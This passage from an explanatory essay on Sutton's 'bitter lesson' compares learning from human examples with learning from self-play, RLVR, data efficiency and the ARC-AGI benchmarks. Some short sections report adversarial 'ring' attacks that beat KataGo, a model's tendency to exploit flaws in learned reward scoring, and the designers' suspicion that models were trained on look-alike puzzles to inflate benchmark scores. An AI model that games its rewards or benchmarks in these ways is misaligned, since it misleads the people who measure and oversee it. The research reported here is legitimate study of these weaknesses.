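The rate *a* runs from 1 for the fastest numbers, which copy the latest output, to 1/49 for the slowest, which average over many steps. The network reads its answer only from the slower half. It solved 91.2 percent of the hard sudokus with this range of speeds, and 81.9 percent when every number changed at the same rate. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles.

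| Model | Weights, without puzzle codes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (Wang and colleagues) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (Jolicoeur-Martineau) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Single state, many speeds (Glass and colleagues) | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shared module, controlled updates (Shakhvalieva and colleagues) | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |

HRM's makers have since tried the design on language, where it did better. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-weight model for about $1,500. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an ordinary transformer of the same size scored 40.6 percent. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each question as a whole, raised the score to 53.2 percent. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised it to 60.7 percent with the same training computation. A version with a single shared module,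 like TRM's, was unstable at this size.

This is the best evidence so far for keeping the two modules. But the changes to training contributed more than the architecture, and a larger transformer with the same training budget reached 56.7 percent, four points below HRM. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the leading language models, so it is unknown whether HRM's lead would grow or disappear.

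Repeated revision, the part of HRM that mattered most on the puzzles, is a general way of turning computation into better answers, as Sutton would predict. But people also revise their answers, so a supporter of the human-cognition route could claim it too. Researchers learned which parts of HRM were useful by removing them one at a time, and HRM's biological story did not help them find out.

### Brooks's reply

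The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has moved to other parts of the work. People invented convolution, and they design each network and prepare its training data. He gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign. Brooks says a person would not make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can judge colour in almost any light. Engineers could build in that ability or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and either way they would be supplying the knowledge. Rogers later made a similar argument about the text used to train language models.

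Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who thought that the time for a chip's power to double was stretching from one year to twenty, and noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with the brain's 20. He was too pessimistic about chips, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar still doubles in less than two years. But investment has grown even faster, which bears out Brooks's warning that only very large companies could afford this kind of research.

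Brooks wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including human work and energy, but the crossing-point model counts only computation. If a general method needs training data that takes people eight years to collect, it cannot overtake its rival in the fifth year, however cheap computers become. In a 2026 appraisal that largely sides with Sutton, Econlib writes that human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to steering systems that learn at scale.

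Using Sutton's cases as a forecast also has problems, because they come from fields with an unusually clear measure of success. In chess, a program wins or loses, and in speech recognition, a transcript matches what the speaker said or doesn't. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that most organisations find it hard to define their goals that precisely, and a method cannot improve by search or learning without a measure of which results are better.

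Sutton also chose cases in which a general method had already succeeded. Other general methods failed. In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM described a system that tried to learn by making random changes to a computer program and keeping instructions that seemed to work. Marvin Minsky later noted that it took about a thousand times longer to solve very simple problems than pure chance would have. A faster computer would not have helped. Before a funder can rely on growing computation, someone has to find a method that improves with it, and Sutton's history does not rule out finding one by studying how people learn.

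## Whether a machine learns more from people or from its own trials

People usually learn a skill partly from others and partly by practising, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. With machines, researchers can separate the two by training one system on human examples and another without them. They have done this with board games, a video game and language models, and the results differ.

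### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by learning from people. One neural network learned to predict strong players' moves, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win. The program used both networks to look ahead through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

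A year later DeepMind removed the human games from the training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the result, AlphaGo Zero. Its designers gave it the rules, a way to score finished games, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. A single network, which started with random weights, took in the board and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

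To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position in a simulation, it picked the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*<sub>total</sub>/(1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average estimated value of the positions the move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the simulations have tried it, *N*<sub>total</sub> is how many times they have tried any move from that position, and *c* controls how much the program explores.

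Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 10 percent. After 100 simulations, the program has tried A 79 times, with an average estimate of 0.10, and B four times, with an average of 0.05. The formula gives 0.175 for A and 0.25 for B, so the program tries B again even though A seems better so far. If B then leads to strong positions, the program will spend more and more of its simulations on it, perhaps 1,200 of the 1,600 by the end.

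Training then raises the network's probability for B from 10 percent towards 75 percent, its share of the simulations. It also moves the network's estimate *v* of the position towards the game's actual result *z*. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training reduces

(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log *p*,

where π is each move's share of the simulations, *p* is the network's probability for it, and Σ adds up the results for all moves. The network therefore learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network can alone. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

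The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same network design and learning method but had started from human games. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

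Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the smaller network only to imitate people. It predicted 54.3 percent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 percent for the network that learned from self-play. But the self-taught player was beating the imitator after 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

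These comparisons establish that a machine can become superhuman at Go without human examples, but they don't fully isolate the effect of human games. The imitator never practised, and Master, which did, also used features that people had designed by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more games with AlphaZero.

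Self-play also solves the cold start problem that Karpathy's web agents could not overcome. Even when both players are unskilled, one of them wins a game of Go, so the first game already provides something to learn from. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

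The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attack still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Human experts could learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The weakness was difficult to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that a version of KataGo trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence. They then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new attacker beat it in 81 percent of games. They also replaced its convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the layout borrowed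 from the visual cortex caused the weakness, but the transformer was vulnerable to rings too.

Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots never exploits them. But human games might not have helped much, since large rings are probably rare in them too. People can easily explain the defence to a novice, who can then apply it to rings of any size. KataGo saw many examples, yet still failed when the shape changed slightly. The attacks show a gap in what KataGo learned from its own trials, but not that copying people would have filled it.

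### Why StarCraft needed human replays

DeepMind's next large game project, AlphaStar, did need human examples. It played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and command armies in real time and can see only part of the map. At each step, AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions, compared with at most 362 in Go, and it learned whether it had won only after thousands of actions.

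In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why self-play gets stuck. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. To switch to aircraft, it has to build them through a long, precise series of steps and then use them well. Its first attempts will lose to copies of itself that use ground troops, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft before the agent can become good with them. Human replays show the agent what competent play with aircraft looks like.

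AlphaStar started by imitating replays of human games, which was enough to place it above 84 percent of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were there only to find the others' weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

The researchers also measured how much the human data contributed, using a simplified version of the game and less training. They used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

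| Use of human replays | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a StarCraft II agent trained without human data was weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game, which was rated 418. Human data also helped after the initial imitation. Reinforcement learning added only 84 rating points to imitation when the agent was free to forget what people did, and most of the later gain came from keeping human strategies in play throughout training. The paper states that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

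People can also supply this knowledge through rewards. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, learned without human replays, although Dota 2 is also a long game with hidden information. Instead, its designers gave it small rewards for intermediate achievements they considered part of good play, such as earning gold and killing opponents, and trained it for ten months.

### DeepSeek's experiment with reasoning

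Language models can practise in a similar way on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models trained this way, one with worked examples and one without.

R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and was then trained directly by trial and error. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct answers and use of the required format. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. If two of the 16 are correct, the average reward for correctness is 0.125, so each correct answer scores 0.875 above average and each wrong one 0.125 below, before scaling. If all 16 are wrong, their correctness rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. DeepSeek avoided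 using a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during practice. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it followed instructions poorly.

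To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the same pretrained model on thousands of readable worked solutions. People had edited these, but R1-Zero and other models had written many of them. After this stage, the model met 72 percent of the requirements on an instruction-following test, compared with 47 percent for R1-Zero, but solved only 59 percent of the AIME problems. Practice and further rounds of examples raised R1's scores to 79.8 percent on AIME and 83 percent on the instruction-following test. R1-Zero learned almost as much competition mathematics without the examples, so they mainly taught R1 to give answers that people could use.

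Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, also removed the human-written practice problems. One model invents programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle gives two of three things, a short program, its input and its output, and the model has to work out the third. Running the program checks the answer. The less often the model solves a puzzle, the larger its reward for inventing it, but it gets no reward for puzzles it always or never solves. This favours puzzles just within its reach. With this training, a model with seven billion weights improved its average on several mathematics tests from 24 to 39 percent, though it had practised only on programming.

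Both experiments began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so neither is equivalent to AlphaGo Zero. They show that such a model can do without many of the examples that developers used to add later. To find out how much each model learned from practice, researchers have to compare what it could do before and after.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

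Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and their results started a dispute that continues. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in *k* attempts.

Models that had practised did better than the original pretrained models, called base models, when each had one attempt per problem. The base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

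Suppose, for example, that training raises a model's chance of solving problem A from 10 to 90 percent but lowers its chance of solving problem B from 1 to 0.01 percent. On a single attempt, its average success rate on the two problems rises from 5.5 to about 45 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model has less than a 3 percent chance of solving B.

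Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of training by trial and error make a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but don't teach it fundamentally new reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This suggests that a language model learns new methods from examples, and that practice makes it more reliable at using the methods it has.

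However, the line between having an ability and acquiring it depends on how many attempts researchers allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant game by luck, but nobody would say it already had that ability. A model that needs hundreds of attempts is also of little use when nobody can check its answers.

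Several papers from 2026 argue that practice does add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice improves the simple steps from which a model builds longer solutions. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 40 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 9,500 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90 percent, it will solve the hard one 35 percent of the time. The complete solution is then a new ability for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

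*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, which increasingly hid the gain. The paper attributes these losses to continued training on problems the model already solves. When the researchers used only the updates from problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. That is better evidence of learning than the newly solved problems alone, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail 256 times in a row and may then succeed in the next 256 without any training.

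Other findings favour Yue and colleagues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent errors in arithmetic, and reports that training changed which answers the models gave but left these representations largely unchanged. This result concerns one kind of reasoning, and a model could learn to combine steps differently without changing how it represents errors in each step.

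*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved but suggests how both sides could be right. Practice makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. On much harder problems, the model never finds a correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems so that a model can work up to the hard ones. Theoretical work discussed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already has a reasonable chance of giving good answers.

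Yue and colleagues' main comparisons used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so they don't establish a limit for the much larger systems companies train today. But they make it harder to credit all of a language model's reasoning to its own trials.

### When human examples can be dropped

These cases suggest when developers can leave out human examples. They need a way to score each attempt without relying on a person's opinion, such as the rules of Go or a test suite for a program. Each attempt also has to use few resources, and the learner has to succeed occasionally before it has learned anything.

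Fast attempts can make up for a low chance of early success. An untrained system that succeeds once in a million attempts would need about 15 hours on average to get its first reward at AlphaGo Zero's rate of 19 games a second. At one attempt a day, which would be fast for many laboratory experiments, it would need about 2,700 years. Learning from slow experiments therefore requires raising the chance of success first, and human knowledge is the obvious way to do it. AlphaStar needed human replays even though StarCraft had a perfect scorer and fast simulated games, because good strategies were so hard to find by chance.

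David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton think that machines can eventually meet these conditions in the real world. In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation cannot produce new discoveries. They propose agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, act directly on the world, and plan in whatever way works best, even if people don't think that way.

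The agents' rewards would come from measured results. A person reading a recipe can only guess how the cake will taste until someone eats it. A health agent might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching agent from exam results. Users would still say what they wanted and how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust which measurements it rewarded. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver and Sutton predict that experience will eventually far exceed the human data that today's systems use.

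They also warn that a machine that imitates human reasoning may inherit human errors. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To correct that theory, it would have had to make predictions, test them and revise its ideas. This is a good argument for adding experiments, but it gives less support for removing human text. People who replaced old theories had usually studied them first, and a machine that starts from current physics has fewer errors to correct than one that starts from nothing.

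A bigger obstacle is that real experience is slow. An agent that waits for exam results gets only a few rewards a year. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn world models so that they can practise in simulation. But an agent that practises against its own predictions will also learn the errors in those predictions, much as KataGo's opponent in self-play shared its blind spots.

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build what he calls a superlearner. The company's proposal is stricter than the essay's. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a system that would discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation."

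Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), a September article in Fortune, reported that the company was valued at $5 billion and had hired researchers from DeepMind. NVIDIA is helping it design computing systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. The company's announcements have been about money, staff and hardware, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, still treats Ineffable's first research result as a future event.

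Silver's earlier work only partly supports the strict version. Sovereign AI, a British state fund, cited AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof when it explained its investment. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but only in games whose exact rules its designers had given it. AlphaGo started from human games, and AlphaProof started from proofs that people had written.

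## How much experience people and machines need to learn

Machines usually need far more experience than people to learn the same thing, whether they learn from human examples or from their own trials. This difference in data efficiency has become AI researchers' main reason to study how people learn. The difference matters less if builders can make up for missing experience with computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

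### A child's words and a model's

A child hears on the order of 100 million words by adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so the models were trained on about 115,000 times as many words as the child hears.

This comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves have about two million fibres, and that each carries about one byte a second. By the age of four, a child who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received

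2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

Llama 3's training text, at roughly four bytes a token, comes to 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By this count, the child has received twice as much data as the model.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million of them, nearly all redundant. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. People evidently don't need all that visual data to become intelligent, though the senses may still matter a great deal, since blind children can hear, touch and act on things.

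Schooling adds few words to the total. A pupil who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute takes in 5.5 million words a year, or 55 million in ten years. But a teacher can choose the next problem to suit the pupil's last mistake, and the pupil can ask questions, whereas a model in pretraining gets its text in a largely random order and can't ask about any of it.

The two learners also end up knowing different things. Llama 3 can write programs, answer in several languages and recall facts from law and medicine, which no adolescent can do. A model that only had to talk like a twelve-year-old would need less text. The ratio of 115,000 therefore exaggerates how much better people are at learning, though we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

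### What fits in a genome

Children also inherit the results of evolution. If hundreds of millions of years of animal life count as pretraining, people may not be especially efficient learners. In "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out how much of that experience could reach a child through its genes.

The human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections in total. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would take at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.)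 The wiring list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even without the strength of each connection.

A genome could list every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which take about 58,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Human genes have to supply rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron connect to which, and one short rule can govern millions of connections. Zador thinks the limit may help, because a rule that has to cover many cases is more likely to be general. He concludes that much animal behaviour comes from evolved wiring, and that AI researchers should study that wiring instead of expecting a cleverer learning algorithm to explain everything.

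In 2024 Zador and his colleagues imitated the bottleneck by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one. The small network had several orders of magnitude fewer weights, yet the larger network could perform almost as well as a fully trained network before any training of its own. On harder problems, it also adapted better to new tasks.

The arithmetic supports Patel's view that evolution supplied more a way of learning than a store of knowledge. A very good learning algorithm could fit in far less than a gigabyte, and so could innate rewards like those Byrnes describes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy human learning, because the program to copy may be short. But a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution had far more trials than any laboratory.

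### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM contest tests what a machine can learn from roughly the amount of language a child gets. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) set out the original rules in *Call for Papers*. In two of the three tracks, entrants had to train on text the organisers supplied, either 10 million or 100 million words modelled on what children hear. In the third, they could choose their own text, up to 100 million words, and add other material such as images. The tests covered grammar and understanding. In a typical grammar test, the model has to give "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps".

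*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), by Warstadt and the other organisers, describes the first round, held in 2023. The winning entries did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. They were transformers trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the 2024 winner combined this exercise with ordinary next-word prediction. Switching between the two gives a model several problems to solve with each sentence. The paper also reports that entries using more computation tended to score higher. A year later the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, and new training exercises and network designs again did best.

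Ideas from child development did worse. Many entrants in the first round tried a curriculum, in which the model trains on simple sentences before complicated ones. Most of these curricula didn't help, and the rest brought modest gains. In 2024 no entry in the track that added pictures beat the organisers' own baseline models. A more promising idea came in 2025, when the organisers let a small model write text and learn from a larger model's feedback, somewhat as a child learns by talking to adults. This produced good language models.

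So far, engineering has worked better in the BabyLM contest than imitating how children learn. This is stronger evidence against particular theories of what helps children than against copying children in general, because sorting sentences by difficulty is a crude imitation of growing up. The contest also shows that a machine can learn most English grammar from about as much language as a child hears. Knowledge of the world is harder to learn from so little text. The best entries of 2024 did only slightly better than chance on questions about how everyday objects and people behave.

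### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Ilya Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental than the amount of training text. In November 2025 he told Patel that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first, only more so. Developers train models on vast numbers of similar problems, which helps explain why the models can do brilliantly on tests and then make elementary mistakes at work.

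Sutskever also answers the argument from evolution. People may have inherited a lot of help with seeing and moving because their ancestors needed to do both, but those distant ancestors didn't do algebra or write programs. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, Sutskever argues, they must have a better way of learning in general. This fits with Zador's arithmetic. Transformer quotes Sutskever's practical conclusion that, after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, AI has returned to "the age of research again, just with big computers."

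The ARC-AGI benchmarks test his claim more directly than most, because their designers try to make every task new.

### Finding a rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules have more steps, and some depend on context or on what a symbol stands for. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training and kept only those that at least two people solved. A human score of 100 percent therefore means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all.

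*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 3 percent of the benchmark's tasks in May 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent. Much smaller systems have also caught up. ARC Prize's annual competition requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026.

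These scores may overstate how well the models deal with new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the next benchmark, explains how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the answers, and train it on the successful reasoning. A new puzzle would then seldom differ much from one the model had practised. The benchmark's designers believe something like this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, they cite a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green, matching ARC's colour code, although nobody had mentioned ARC or its colours to the model.

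AlexNot, a program inspired by cognitive science, has also made some progress on these puzzles. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It has no neural network. Instead, it searches for short programs that explain the examples, using built-in detectors for things such as objects and symmetry. AlexNot solved 13.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combining it with the 2025 winner, a neural network, raised the score on the competition's leaderboard to 31.5 percent. AlexNot is very cheap to run, but it scores far below the best networks, as one would expect from Sutton's history.

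### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers allowed no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they deliberately made the private games used for official scores different from the public ones.

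To see how people cope, the designers brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. (The data that ARC Prize released with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* cover 458 people.)

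The benchmark measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores

(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it.

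momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this guarantees people a high score and punishes any machine that is slightly worse than they are. The criticism is fair as far as the headline goes. A machine could have finished most of the levels and still have scored close to zero, and the average person would not have scored 100 percent.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described ARC Prize's study of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game like Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result. This is close to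 Sutskever's complaint.

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and made up its own shorthand for planning. Lake and colleagues had described human learning as this kind of model building.

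| Model | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard setup therefore comes from memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning set to "none", well above its best score without the adapter. A computer can keep an exact record of earlier moves and thoughts more easily than a person can.

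These results are strong evidence against Sutskever's claim as a general description of current systems, at least for short tasks in a simple world. They don't settle the question, because outsiders can't tell how many similar games the newest models had been trained on. The ability is also uneven. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 6 percent on the games.

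The benchmark measures efficiency by counting moves, which leaves out the thinking behind them. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but at roughly 16 times the cost. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is at most about $21 a game. Before playing, Astra had also been trained on more text than any person could read.

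### The bet of Flapping Airplanes

Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded a new laboratory, Flapping Airplanes, to build models that learn from much less data. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) reports that the laboratory raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

The founders of Flapping Airplanes treat the brain's data efficiency as a lower bound on what a machine could achieve. They explain in AIChief's *Flapping Airplanes* that the brain proves there are learning algorithms very different from today's. Since chips are so much faster than neurons, a machine might do better still. The founders don't want to copy the brain closely. They compare present systems to large airliners and want to build something between an airliner and a bird, hence the company's name.

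The first half of this argument is strong, since people are physical systems and do learn from 100 million words. The second half is less certain because brains, although slow, have far more connections than current models have weights, and nobody knows how much their efficiency depends on those extra connections.

In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn of Sequoia makes the financial case for the laboratory. He argues that data, not computation, now limits progress, and he thinks such a laboratory should make many bets over five to ten years, most of them unlikely to work. The founders would not say when they expected results. Other researchers have been testing how far present methods can go on a fixed supply of text.

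### Paying for data with computation

The brain may itself use more computation to learn from less data. By LeCun's rough figure of 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a brain performs about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 13 years. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nine times as many, but on 115,000 times as many words as a person hears in that time. The brain therefore performs about 12,000 times as many operations per word. Most of them must serve other purposes, such as seeing and moving, but the rest could still be enough for people to process each sentence more thoroughly and learn more from it.

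The simplest way for a machine to work harder is to read the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 language models to measure what repetition is worth. They found that *U* tokens of text, repeated *R* times after the first reading, are worth about as much as

*U* + 15.4*U*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/15.4</sup>)

tokens of new text. Four readings are worth 3.7 times the original text, almost as good as new material. Sixteen readings are worth 10.6 times as much. However many times the model reads it, the value never exceeds 16.4 times the original, and in practice too much repetition can make a model worse, because it starts to memorise.

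*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a developer could improve a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The researchers used 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears. They first found that penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual prevents much of the memorising, so larger networks keep improving. They then trained several networks separately and combined their predictions, a method known as an ensemble.

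Ensembles help because separately trained networks make different mistakes. Suppose three networks predict the correct next word with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.74, 0.74 and 3.32 bits, or 1.60 on average. Averaging their probabilities gives the word a probability of 0.43, for a loss of only 1.21 bits, because the two better predictions largely offset the worst one.

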